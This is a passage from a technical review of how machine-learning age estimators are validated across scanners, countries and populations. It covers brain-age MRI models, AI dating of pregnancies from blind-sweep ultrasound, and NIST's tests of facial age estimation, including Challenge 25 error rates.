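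gap = real difference in the brain + pull towards the training mean + offset from the scanner, software or population + random error.

The MAE in healthy people combines all of these, and a lower MAE doesn't always mean a more useful gap. A network that returned everyone's exact chronological age would have an MAE of zero, but its gap would also be zero for every patient.

The offset can be much larger than the effect of a disease. In *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders*, researchers applied a published model to scans from a Dutch study. The model overestimated patients' ages by 10.9 years on average and healthy controls' ages by 8.2 years. The cortex measured thinner in this sample than in healthy people of the same ages on the training scanners, and the model associates a thinner cortex with older age. Without controls from the same scanners,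 the researchers could have mistaken the full 10.9 years for severe premature ageing. Subtracting the controls' average leaves 2.7 years for the patients, a quarter of the original figure.

### The same person on different scanners

Scanning one person several times within hours isolates the acquisition shift, because the brain hardly changes in that time. Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, used scans of 40 people, 30 of them with multiple sclerosis. Each person had two scans on each of three machines within four hours, and got up and walked a few steps between the two. The machines were a General Electric scanner and a Siemens scanner, both with a field strength of 3 tesla, and a 1.5-tesla Siemens scanner.

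Bos and colleagues ran three public models on the scans: brainageR, which uses a statistical regression, and the deep networks MIDI and DeepBrainNet. For each model, they calculated the smallest detectable change, the difference between two estimates that measurement error alone would exceed only 5% of the time. It equals 1.96 × √2 × the standard error of a single measurement. All figures in the table are in years.

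| Model | MAE reported by its developers | Smallest detectable change, same scanner | Smallest detectable change, different scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 4.9 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| MIDI | 3.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| DeepBrainNet | 3.7 | 2.4 | 22.7 |

With brainageR, the average brain-age gap was just over four years larger in people with MS than in controls. An increase of that size in one patient would show up in two scans from the same machine, but not in scans from two different machines.

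The MAE reported by a model's developers does not show whether its estimates will be consistent between scanners. DeepBrainNet had a lower MAE than brainageR and the largest training set of the three models (11,729 people from 18 datasets), but it was by far the least consistent between scanners. Its estimates were regularly lower on the GE machine, and correcting for a fixed offset would not fix this. On a measure of agreement that ignores constant differences, where 1 is perfect, DeepBrainNet scored 0.97 between the two Siemens machines but only 0.61 to 0.63 between either of them and the GE. The Siemens machines had different field strengths but used the same type of scan sequence, so the manufacturer or the sequence probably mattered more here than field strength.

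Field strength can still matter for other models. *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging* describes a test on 60 healthy people, each scanned at both 1.5 and 3 tesla. Changing the scanner shifted the age estimates enough to need a correction.

Other repeat-scan studies also found fairly stable results on a single machine. In *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions*, three models had smallest detectable changes of 2.2 to 3.8 years for scans half an hour apart. The model in *Local Brain-Age* estimates an age for each point in the brain. Its median agreement was 0.98 between repeat scans on one machine and 0.76 between a Siemens and a Philips scanner, though only 11 people were scanned on both.

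Brain age estimates also vary with the type of scan. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* compared each patient's estimates from several types of hospital scan. The estimates differed from the patient's own average by 2.0 years when the comparison included only the scan types used to retrain the model, and by 4.4 years when it included all the types.

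### Sites and scanners outside the training data

*BASE* (Dular and Špiclin, 2024), a standardised evaluation of brain-age networks, compares models on scans from several sites, tests them on a new site, checks whether repeat scans give consistent estimates, and checks whether estimates for the same people rise sensibly over the years. Repeat scans alone can't establish accuracy, since a network that estimated an age of 50 for everyone would be perfectly repeatable. Dular and Špiclin trained each of four network designs five times from different random starting weights, which helps to distinguish a better design from a lucky training run.

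Results at new sites range from almost no loss of accuracy to errors of decades. *OpenMAP-BrainAge* (2025) reports an MAE of 3.87 years on the model's original test data and 3.54 years on cognitively normal people in AIBL, an Australian study. The difference was not statistically significant, while the error of most competing models rose by 0.14 to 0.61 years. *A Two-Stage Multi-Modal MRI Framework for Lifespan Brain Age Prediction* (2026) tested networks that covered every age from before birth to old age. On outside data, the MAE of the networks used for comparison exceeded 26 years for adults and 36 years for elderly people. The researchers attribute this to the networks' wide age range, which means an unfamiliar scan can push the estimate to any age. Their own model first classifies the stage of life and then estimates an age within it, which limits the error if the stage is correct.

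More labelled scans don't necessarily help on unfamiliar equipment. In *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI* (2026), using all the age labels instead of 5% of them to train one version of the network lowered the MAE from 5.6 to 4.7 years at a 3-tesla site but raised it from 9.4 to 14.2 years at a 1.5-tesla site. The network may have learned signs of age that hold only on the stronger scanners, although the two sites had just 32 and 56 people and may have differed in other ways.

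He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SurfAge-Net*, tested five networks on the brains of fetuses and newborns, where age errors are measured in days. They trained on the Developing Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, and then used scans from two hospitals in Gansu, China. The table gives the MAE in weeks.

| Network | Training source | 16 term newborns, Gansu | 49 fetuses, Gansu |
|---|---|---|---|
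| SurfAge-Net | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| MS-SiT | 0.51 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| PVTv2-B1 | 0.57 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| PVTv1-Tiny | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| PoolFormer-S12 | 0.68 | 1.26 | 1.77 |

All five networks performed worse on both outside groups, and their ranking changed. MS-SiT was second best on data from the training source but worst on the Gansu newborns, so an internal test would have been an unreliable way to choose a network for that hospital.

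SurfAge-Net's error of 0.63 weeks on 16 infants has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.90 weeks, so its apparent loss of accuracy on newborns could be due to chance. MS-SiT's loss of accuracy is too large for chance to explain. The fetal result is statistically stronger, but it combines the effects of several differences. The fetal scans came from a different machine and needed an extra step to build a three-dimensional image from thick slices, and the home test set included both fetuses and newborns.

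He and colleagues then used the gap to look for delayed development in babies born early. In the training source, moderately preterm babies had delays of up to about 0.2 weeks in parts of the left half of the brain. At the Gansu maternity hospital, the average delay was about 0.7 weeks. He and colleagues regard the second result as consistent with the first, but some of the larger delay could be an offset that affects every baby scanned there. The 16 term newborns could have served as controls, because their average signed error would have revealed an offset of half a week, but the published comparison gives only the size of their errors, not the direction.

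### Singapore

A network doesn't always lose accuracy on a new population. In *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function*, Cheng, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied a network trained on 34,285 scans, mostly of White people, to Singaporeans without changing it. The MAE was 3.99 years in a group of 694 older adults and 3.47 years in another of 215. Retraining on local scans lowered these figures only slightly, to 3.32 and 3.27.

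The same network failed on 678 Singaporean children aged 4 to 11, and its estimates barely differed among the younger ones. Its MAE was 2.57 years, lower than for the older adults only because the children were so close in age. Retraining cut the error to 0.63 years. The original training data included few young children, which probably explains the failure more than ancestry does.

The retraining also changed the result. With the retrained network, children whose gap rose faster between the ages of about four and a half and seven and a half went on to do better on a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. The original network showed no significant link, so a poorly fitting model can hide a finding as well as create a false one.

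### Latin America and other countries

Moguilner, Baez and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia*, made the most ambitious comparison between populations, with 5,306 people from 15 countries, seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. They used recordings of brain activity instead of structural scans. Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, covered 2,953 people, and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through the scalp, covered 2,353. From each recording they calculated how the activity of 82 brain regions varies together, then trained separate networks for fMRI and EEG on healthy people.

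The table gives the mean signed error in years for healthy people.

| Trained on | Tested on | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | Other countries | +0.69 | +1.07 |
| Other countries | Latin America | +5.60 | +5.24 |
| Latin America | Other countries | −2.52 | −2.34 |
| Latin America | Latin America | +3.18 | +5.34 |

Moguilner and colleagues interpret the positive errors as faster brain ageing in Latin America. They link it to national conditions with a second model, which predicts each person's brain-age gap from their diagnosis and their country's income inequality, air pollution and burden of disease. In Latin America, this model explained 37% of the variation in gaps. Diagnosis was the strongest predictor, followed by inequality. However, the model uses the same inequality figure for everyone in a country, and the study has only seven Latin American countries. The apparent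 effect of inequality could therefore come from anything else that differs between those countries, such as their scanners or the way their clinics recruit volunteers.

They also checked several technical explanations. Signal quality did not differ between the groups, and in the fMRI data it did not predict the gap. The results changed little when they rescaled the gaps to give every scanner type the same minimum and maximum, or when they adjusted for age and education. In fMRI, it made no difference whether people had their eyes open or closed.

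The scanner checks don't rule out an offset between machines. Two machines can give equally clean signals that still differ. The rescaling depends on the two most extreme people on each scanner type, so it can't be relied on to remove a difference in averages.

Two other results are better evidence that the overestimates come from the people themselves. Networks trained in other countries overestimated Latin Americans' ages by similar amounts from EEG and fMRI, which use entirely different equipment. The fMRI overestimate was also larger for Latin American women (6.9 years) than for men (3.7 years). A scanner offset would affect both sexes equally unless they were scanned on different machines.

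The last row of the table is harder to explain by faster ageing. A network trained on Latin Americans learns what is normal for Latin Americans, so its average error on other Latin Americans should be near zero. In EEG it was +5.34 years, about the same as for the network trained elsewhere. With 298 people tested, chance can't explain an error that large. Something in the training or the choice of test data must have pushed the estimates up, and it may also have contributed to the +5.24.

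The healthy Latin Americans in the fMRI data averaged 65.3 years and the others 53.6, so age mimicry should have made the network trained elsewhere underestimate the Latin Americans' ages. In the least-squares rule from the first section, k equals the share of age variation that a model explains, which was 0.40 for this network. The expected shift is therefore 0.6 × (53.6 − 65.3), or about −7 years. The observed gap was +5.60 years, so some other effect must have added more than 12 years. Bos and colleagues cite studies that found gaps of 6 to 12 years in people with MS, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large in healthy volunteers.

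Moguilner and colleagues write that positive errors are overestimates of age, but their printed formula subtracts the predicted age from the real one, which would make positive errors underestimates. If the formula is right, age mimicry alone would produce the signs of both cross-regional results. The formula is probably a misprint, because people with Alzheimer's disease had larger positive errors than people of the same age with milder impairment, and the formula would mean that the brains of those with Alzheimer's looked younger. Other researchers can settle this with the processed data, which are public.

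The study gives good evidence that these networks do not transfer between the two groups of countries, but it doesn't establish how many of the 5.6 years reflect ageing. A more direct test would be to scan Latin American and other volunteers of the same ages, recruited in the same way, on one machine.

### Harmonising sites

Researchers often try to remove scanner offsets statistically. A typical method treats each measurement, such as cortical thickness in one region, as

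measurement = effect of age and sex + site shift + individual variation.

Harmonisation estimates and removes each site's shift, and often its difference in spread. This works well if the sites scan similar people. If they scan different populations, the shift includes both the scanner's effect and any real difference between the populations. Suppose a scanner in Lima makes brains look three years older than one in Tokyo does, and the volunteers in Lima really have brains that look two years older. The data show a difference of five years, and harmonisation removes all of it, including the two years that are real.

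Subtracting the average gap of local controls, as in the Dutch study of depression, has the same limit. It works for comparing patients with controls at one site, but it would also remove any real difference between Dutch volunteers and the people in the training data.

Separating scanner effects from population differences requires scanning the same people on both machines. Given the measurement errors that Bos and colleagues found, scanning 20 people on two scanners would let researchers estimate the average offset between them to within about 1.5 years for brainageR, but only to within about five years for DeepBrainNet.

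Satpathi, Gebre and colleagues (2025), in *Developing scanner change invariant brain age models for aging and dementia studies*, used scans of 113 people taken on two manufacturers' machines less than a week apart. They matched the brightness of the images and gave their network the scanner type as an extra input. Brain age estimates from the two machines apparently still differed by an average of 2.17 years with one version of the network and 1.71 with another. This approach needs training scans from each type of scanner, so it can't help a hospital that buys a new type.

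### Correcting with the known age

The pull towards the training mean can distort a comparison between groups of different ages. The usual correction, described in the first section, uses the person's real age. In *ReBA-Pred-Net* (2026), the researchers fit a line, predicted age = b₀ + b₁ × real age, to the healthy people in the training set and then compute

corrected estimate = original estimate − b₀ + (1 − b₁) × real age.

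The last term adds information about the person's real age to the estimate. If a network outputs 45 for every scan, then b₀ = 45 and b₁ = 0, so the corrected estimate equals the person's real age and the MAE is zero, even though the network's output doesn't depend on the scan.

Networks that do use the scan can benefit in the same way. The next table applies the formulas from the first section to people whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. The noise is the standard deviation of what the scan shows for people of the same age, and the typical error is the root mean squared error, both in years.

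| Noise in the scans | b₁ | Typical error before correction | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 45 | 0.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |

The third network is hardly better than guessing the average age, which would give a typical error of 15 years, but after correction it looks as accurate as the first. *Mind the gap*, a study of how researchers score brain-age models, also found that correction generally makes even poor models look highly accurate, and recommends inspecting the uncorrected figures.

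The same distortion can affect repeat tests. In *Brain-age estimation with a low-cost EEG-headset*, 84 people had two recordings a week apart. The correction raised the correlation between the two sets of estimates from 0.77 to 0.94, but the average difference between a person's two estimates grew from 3.8 to 4.6 years. The correlation rose because the correction used the same known age in both sessions, not because the estimates became more reliable.

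The choice of people used to fit the line also matters. *Federated Learning for MRI-based BrainAGE* (2025) fitted it to the stroke patients being studied, using nine tenths of them at a time to correct the rest. Each patient is left out of the fit used to correct their own gap, but the patients' average gap still becomes about zero. This removes any scanner offset they all share, along with any extra ageing they have in common. The corrected gaps can therefore show which stroke patients have older-looking brains than other stroke patients, but not whether the group differs from healthy people.

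## Gestational age from ultrasound across countries, devices and operators

Unlike brain age, gestational age has a true value to check estimates against, provided someone scans the mother early enough. Gestational age is counted from the first day of the last menstrual period. Many women are unsure of that date or have irregular cycles, so sonographers measure the fetus from crown to rump, ideally between 11 and 14 weeks, when fetuses of the same age differ little in size. *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images* (Benson, Walton and colleagues, 2025) gives the precision of this measurement as three to seven days. Researchers calculate the age at a later scan by adding the days since the early one.

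After 14 weeks the fetus curls up too much for a crown-rump measurement. Sonographers then measure the head, abdomen and thigh bone in standard cross-sections, and a formula turns the lengths into an age. A widely used one, by Hadlock and colleagues, is

age in days = 7 × (10.85 + 0.0006 × HC × FL + 0.067 × BPD + 0.0168 × AC),

where HC is the head's circumference, FL the length of the femur, BPD the width of the head and AC the abdomen's circumference, all in millimetres. Measurements of 175, 33, 47 and 150 mm give 140 days, or 20 weeks.

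The formula assumes a fetus of average size. If all four of those measurements were 5% smaller, the estimate would fall by about four days. For a fetus near 36 weeks, with measurements of 325, 69, 88 and 320 mm, the same 5% reduction would lower the estimate by 13 days. Fetuses also vary more in size as pregnancy advances, which increases the error further.

Errors of a few days in gestational age matter because treatment depends on time limits, and a one-week error can put a woman on the wrong side of one. Doctors may give steroids when they expect a preterm birth, meaning one before 37 weeks. Women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, should ideally start taking aspirin before 20 weeks.

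### Blind sweeps

Staff at many clinics lack the training to find the standard cross-sections. In a blind sweep, the operator instead moves the probe along a fixed path over the abdomen without looking for any part of the fetus. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system for gestational age* (Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses six sweeps, three from bottom to top and three from left to right. During training, the network receives such videos paired with the gestational age from an early scan, so it can learn from whatever parts of the fetus appear.

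Many frames show little or nothing of the fetus. Benson and colleagues' network therefore returns an uncertainty with each estimate. Their software takes one frame per second, discards the most uncertain ones and uses the rest to update a running estimate. In the standard form of this method, called a Kalman filter, each new frame moves the running estimate towards its own by the fraction

u²/(u² + f²),

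where u is the uncertainty of the running estimate and f that of the frame. Blurred frames therefore count for less. The running estimate starts at 140 days, so a video with very few useful frames would leave the result too close to 20 weeks.

The operator still affects the result. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, a 2022 study in the US and Zambia, reports that its network's average error was 1.4 days smaller than that of standard measurement. The network also met the study's accuracy requirement on sweeps by Zambian novices, who had eight hours of training according to the preprint, *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings* (2022). But Benson and colleagues note that its estimates were less accurate on novices' sweeps than on sonographers'.

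### Zambia and North Carolina

Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, followed 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, each pregnant with one fetus that had no known major abnormality. Sonographers set the reference date from a crown-rump measurement before 14 weeks. The researchers then assigned later visits to random dates, which spread them evenly over the rest of pregnancy.

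At each visit, a novice with one day of training first scanned the woman with the Butterfly iQ+, a low-cost handheld probe that works with a tablet. The novice entered the height of the uterus, which the software used to set the number of sweeps and the probe's depth, and then made a series of ten-second sweeps. The screen did not show the ultrasound image or the estimated age, and the novice had to repeat any poor-quality sweep. A trained sonographer then measured the same fetus on a high-specification machine. Neither the novice nor the sonographer knew the reference date or the other's result.

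The researchers decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in MAE lay within two days of zero. The main comparison covered weeks 14 to 27, because about 85% of women in low- and middle-income countries have had their first antenatal visit by then. The table gives the errors in days.

| Weeks of pregnancy | Women | MAE, novice with AI | MAE, sonographer | Difference (95% interval) |
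|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 399 | 3.19 | 3.03 | +0.16 (−0.14 to +0.45) |
| 28–36 | 359 | 6.07 | 7.12 | −1.06 (−1.72 to −0.40) |
| 37–40 | 175 | 11.54 | 9.10 | +2.43 (+1.19 to +3.68) |

In the main comparison, the novices would have passed even with a margin of half a day. The device returned an estimate for all but one woman. Many clinics have no sonographer and estimate gestational age from the last menstrual period or the height of the uterus. In the same weeks of pregnancy, these estimates had errors of 7.4 and 7.1 days, respectively.

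In Zambia, the novices' error was 0.18 days smaller than the sonographers' (95% interval −0.56 to +0.20). In North Carolina, it was 0.49 days larger (+0.05 to +0.94). Stringer and colleagues call these results similar, and both are well inside the margin. But the 0.67-day difference between the two countries is probably not due to chance alone. Body size may explain part of it. The American women had a higher body mass index (BMI), and among the 97 women in the study with a BMI of 30 or more, the novices' error was 0.70 days larger than the sonographers'. The sonographers may also have been more accurate in one country than in the other.

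### What the design adds to a test on stored images

Stored images usually come from trained staff with good machines, so a test on them can't show what happens when a beginner presses too lightly or moves the probe too fast. Stringer and colleagues tested novices, a low-cost probe and the network together in two countries. Testing them together matters because, in the bone-age stress test, some alterations raised the error only on images from a new hospital. But the 0.16-day difference combines several effects. For example, a good network may have made up for a worse image.

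Blinding the sonographers made the human comparison fairer, because sonographers who know the expected age tend to measure towards it. Researchers cannot remove this bias from archived measurements. Benson and colleagues suspect it affected their Indian data, where standard measurement after 18 weeks was about a day more accurate than expected from published results.

The early reference date also has some error. Benson and colleagues cite an average error of 2.8 days for crown-rump dating, measured against known dates of conception. An MAE of about three days may therefore come mostly from error in the reference. This affects the comparison between the two methods much less than it affects either figure alone, because both are measured against the same reference.

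Scanning the same women twice also cancels out some of the variation between pregnancies. Judging by the published standard errors, a study with separate groups would have needed about 550 women per group to estimate the difference as precisely.

However, the network's developers had trained it on scans from both countries, the US and Zambia. The wider project behind the network had also collected sweeps with a Butterfly probe. The study is therefore strong evidence that novices can use this device, but weak evidence about how well the network works in countries absent from its training data.

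### Late pregnancy and unusual growth

In weeks 37 to 40, the novices with AI did worse than the sonographers, since the whole interval is above zero. Stringer and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive because the interval crosses the two-day margin. Neither group did well, given that these visits fell within a 28-day period and assigning every woman the middle of it would have given an MAE of about seven days.

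The network's errors at this stage seem to have been mostly in one direction. Its estimates were within seven days of the reference for 28% of the women and within 14 days for 66%. If the errors had followed a bell curve centred on zero, an MAE of 11.54 days would have put about 37% within seven days. An average offset of about 11 days, with a standard deviation of seven days, fits the figures much better. The network probably underestimated gestational age, since these weeks are at the upper end of the training ages, where the pull towards the training mean lowers estimates. The sonographers' errors fit a curve centred on zero fairly well. Stringer and colleagues advise against using the tool to date a pregnancy at term.

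They also didn't design the study to test pregnancies with conditions that make dating difficult, such as hypertension or diabetes. Restricted growth is a particular concern because a network that relies on size will underestimate the age of a growth-restricted fetus. The fetus will then seem a normal size for its supposed age, and the clinic may miss the problem. This network may rely partly on size, since its developers trained it on sweeps with a known scale.

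In *Machine learning for accurate estimation of fetal gestational age*, Lee, Bradburn and colleagues (2023) removed all information about scale from their images, so their network had to use appearance, such as the folds of the brain, the brightness of the liver and the hardening of the bones. At 32 to 37 weeks, its MAE was 4.7 days for fetuses later born in the lightest tenth for their age and sex, compared with 7.4 days for the Hadlock formula. For those born in the heaviest tenth, the MAEs were 5.3 and 10.6 days.

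This is good evidence that appearance can be a better guide to age than size late in pregnancy. It is less direct evidence about restricted growth, because the lightest tenth includes small but healthy babies. The network can still make large errors when development is abnormal. In one fetus with achondroplasia, the network's error was 0.3 weeks until the scan at 36 weeks, when it exceeded three weeks.

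### Image studies from several countries

Lee and colleagues trained their network on scans from INTERGROWTH-21st, which followed healthy pregnancies in Brazil, China, India, Italy, Kenya, Oman, the UK and the US. The MAE was 3.5 days (95% interval 3.4 to 3.7) on 424 other pregnancies from the same project, and 4.1 days (4.0 to 4.2) on 2,304 pregnancies from INTERBIO-21st, a later project that included women with malnutrition, malaria and HIV. The network was therefore slightly less accurate on the later project, by about half a day. Lee and colleagues report no significant loss, but the two intervals don't overlap.

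All the scans came from the same model of Philips machine, and trained sonographers followed the same protocol in both projects. The test therefore comes close to isolating the effect of a population shift, which few studies of age estimators do. The projects also differed in how they determined the reference gestational age. The first used the last menstrual period, checked against an early scan, and the second used the crown-rump measurement.

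Three of the six INTERBIO-21st sites were in countries that had supplied training images (Brazil, Kenya and the UK), and three were in new countries (Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand). The MAE ranged from 3.6 to 4.6 days across sites. Lee and colleagues identify the sites only by letter, so readers can't tell whether the new countries had the larger errors. The study also doesn't show how the network would perform on another machine. A network that depends on brightness and texture may be more sensitive to a change of machine than a formula that uses lengths.

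Benson and colleagues used several machines and far more data, training on images from 78,531 pregnancies in Australia, India and the UK. Their 742 test fetuses came from the same archives, so this test was internal. The network's MAE was 1.5 days in the UK, 2.2 in Australia and 3.5 in India. Standard measurement of the same fetuses had errors of 2.4, 3.7 and 5.4 days, so the network reduced the error by a similar proportion in each country (35% to 41%). This suggests that the Indian scans were harder to date by any method, perhaps because more of them came from late pregnancy, and not that the network performed poorly on Indian fetuses.

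One of their comparisons is misleading. For scans at 10 to 14 weeks, they report that the network's error of 1.3 days is a 54% improvement on the 2.8-day benchmark. But the 1.3 days is the network's error relative to crown-rump dating, while the 2.8 days is the error of crown-rump dating relative to the date of conception. A network could reproduce the crown-rump date perfectly and still be off from the date of conception by 2.8 days on average. *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design for this stage, in which two sonographers measured each fetus independently so that the researchers could also model the error in the reference.

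### New sites in 2026

In July 2026, Angelica Willis and colleagues at Google published a study that tested a network in Kenya, a country new to it. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports that they took an existing blind-sweep network, originally trained on data from the US and Zambia, and adapted it using data from 120 women in Chicago. They then tested it on 192 other women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi. Novices made the sweeps, and the pregnancies were between 16 and 36 weeks.

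The MAE was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 days in Nairobi, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall MAE was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for standard assessment, and this result met a stricter margin of one day. This is better evidence of transfer to a new country than the Zambian result, though it comes from a single city.

The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago but only 1.8% in Nairobi. The Nairobi novices had six hours of hands-on training, while those in Chicago had a handout, verbal instructions and a brief demonstration. Training is therefore a more likely explanation than any difference between the women scanned. Only five novices took part, too few to show how much accuracy varies between operators.

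Swarray Deen and colleagues have planned a larger test of Benson and colleagues' system with 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. None of the system's training images came from these countries. Midwives will make the sweeps and sonographers will measure the same women, both with the same type of handheld device. A better machine therefore can't explain a difference between the two methods, as it could in Stringer and colleagues' study. Recruitment was due to finish by September 2026. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Zambia that will examine how to introduce AI dating into care.

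### A pooled result that points the wrong way

*Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation* (Naz, Noorani and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of published studies. Among six studies that used still images, the four with external validation had a pooled error of 3.73 days (95% interval 2.36 to 5.10), compared with 5.11 days (1.85 to 8.37) for those with only internal validation. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that networks are more accurate on unfamiliar data.

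The intervals overlap so much that the externally validated networks could also be about two days worse. Results also vary between studies far more than chance would explain. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of this variation not due to chance, was 98% in the first group and 96% in the second.

The two groups contain different networks doing different tasks. One of the two internally validated studies estimated age from the gestational sac in the first weeks of pregnancy and had an error of seven days, the largest of any stage. This study raises its group's average error regardless of how validation affects error.

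The inputs to the pooled estimate are also doubtful. For an externally validated study that measured the width of the cerebellum, Naz and colleagues used an error of 1.54 days, but Benson and colleagues give the study's MAE as about 5.4 days. The lower figure is close to the study's mean signed error, the difference between the average automated and manual estimates. Using 5.4 days would raise the pooled error of the externally validated studies to roughly five days and remove most of the gap.

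The 5.11 days may be a mistake too. Naz and colleagues report the same error, interval and I² for the three studies that used convolutional networks, although their table shows that one of those three had external validation. The pooled error for blind sweeps, 2.55 days, is also questionable because it includes *Development of a Machine Learning Model for Sonographic Assessment of Gestational Age* (Lee, Willis and colleagues, 2023), which used standard images and videos aimed at the standard cross-sections.

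To measure the effect of new data, researchers have to run the same network on both familiar and new data. When Lee, Bradburn and colleagues did so, the error rose from 3.5 days on the familiar data to 4.1 days on the new data.

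## The NIST tests of facial age estimation

The studies of X-rays and scans mostly tested one or a few models, and each study used its own data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs every facial age estimation algorithm submitted to it on the same photographs, so differences between algorithms can't come from differences between test sets, as they could in the pooled ultrasound results. The first report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, May 2024), covered six algorithms and about eleven million photographs. Its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) dates the latest refresh of NIST's results to 29 July 2026.

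### Hidden photographs

Any developer can enter free of charge. The developer encrypts the finished software and sends it to NIST. NIST runs the software on photographs the developer never sees and scores only the ages the software returns.

A developer who had the test photographs could train on them, or train many networks and submit the one that scored best on them. Either would lower the published error without improving the estimates for people outside the test. Something similar but milder happened with the collarbone model, which did better on the people used to choose its design than on new people.

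Hiding the photographs prevents developers from training on them, but only slows down tuning based on the test results. A developer may submit a new version every four months and can see from the published results where the last one went wrong. The test uses more than 100,000 photographs of young adults of each type, so a version is very unlikely to rank first by luck. However, a developer could learn, for example, that its estimates are two years too high on visa photographs, and correct for a peculiarity of those photographs that is absent from other cameras' images.

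NIST (2026) describes the four types of photograph. The last column gives the approximate number of images of people aged 18 to 24, the group for which Hanaoka and colleagues report their main errors.

| Type | Where the photographs come from | Size in pixels | Images, ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | US consulates in Mexico | 252 × 300 | 858,000 |
| Mugshot | US police, after an arrest | Mostly 480 × 640 | 377,000 |
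| Application | Interviews at US immigration offices | 300 × 300 | 112,000 |
| Border | Webcams operated by US immigration officers | 240 × 300 | 236,000 |

The reference label is the age in the official record that accompanies each photograph. Some records also give sex and country of birth.

The application and border photographs show people from the same international population but were taken with different equipment, so comparing the two sets nearly isolates an acquisition shift. Comparing people from different regions within the application photographs nearly isolates a population shift, because the offices follow one standard that requires a plain background and no glasses. Few of the medical studies could make either comparison.

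### Averages over groups

For its main ranking, NIST calculates a separate MAE for each sex at each age from 18 to 30, then averages the 26 values with equal weight. An ordinary average over all the images would mostly reflect the ages and nationalities that are common in the archive. For the results by region, NIST uses 12 groups, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth.

The weighting of groups can change a result a lot. One test measures the share of minors whom an algorithm estimates to be 25 or older. For the second version of the algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, the rates among 14- to 17-year-olds in the application photographs were 0.5% for boys and 2.4% for girls. Weighting the sexes equally gives an average of about 1.5%. Weighting each age and region equally as well raises it to 2.3%, because the archive has relatively few people from the groups with the highest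 rates.

Weighting groups equally makes a small group's errors visible, but it doesn't give the error rate to expect at a particular website or border post. To estimate that rate, Hanaoka and colleagues recommend testing on the mix of ages and sexes that the system will be used on.

### Challenge 25

Age estimates are often wrong by several years, so a shop or website that must keep out under-18s can require visitors to look at least 25. Under this policy, called Challenge 25, anyone whose estimate is below 25 has to prove their age another way, for example with an identity document. NIST's false positive rate is the share of minors estimated to be 25 or older. It is lower than the false-adult rate, which is the share of minors estimated to be 18 or older.

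The rate rises steeply with age. For the first algorithm from the US company ROC, it was 2% at age 14 and 10% at 17, and 30% of 20-year-olds passed. A test with many 14-year-olds would therefore make any algorithm look safer.

Hanaoka and colleagues also combine the rates into two overall figures. The first is the share of minors who pass, averaged over ages 13 to 17 with less weight on the youngest. The second is the share of adults who need another check, averaged over ages 18 to 71 with equal weight on each age. The table shows both for four algorithms at different challenge ages.

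| Algorithm | Challenge age | Minors who pass | Adults who need another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula-000 | 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| Idemia-002 | 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| Yoti-003 | 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| Yoti-003 | 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| Viante-000 | 25 | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| Viante-000 | 31 | 0.3% | 18.8% |

At a challenge age of 25, Viante's algorithm passes about 40 times as many minors as Regula's. Raising Viante's challenge age to 31 removes the difference, but the share of adults who are checked is then 6 percentage points higher than with Regula's at 25. Much of the gap therefore comes from Viante's algorithm consistently overestimating age. An operator can offset this without changing the software, much as the Georgian team did for bone age.

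Seven of the 54 years of age from 18 to 71 are below 25, so an algorithm that made no errors would send 7/54, or 13%, of adults in this range for another check. Viante's 3.6% is lower only because it overestimates the ages of so many people under 25. A site whose visitors are mostly young would send far more than 13% of them for another check. Idemia's second algorithm places only 3% of 18-year-olds at 25 or above, so the other 97% would need another check.

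NIST also lets developers submit a function that returns only whether someone is over an age threshold. These functions did no better than comparing an estimated age with the threshold, whereas direct classification had worked best for the dental networks later tested in Brazil. But the NIST result is weak evidence about whether direct classification helps, because five of the first six developers had reused their age estimates in these functions, as Rijo notes.

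### Progress since the first report

The best algorithms have improved on all four types of photograph. The table gives the MAE in years for people aged 18 to 24.

| Type | Best of 6, May 2024 | Best of 33, August 2025 | Worst of 33, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Application | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Border | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Visa | 3.2 | 2.6 | 10.5 |

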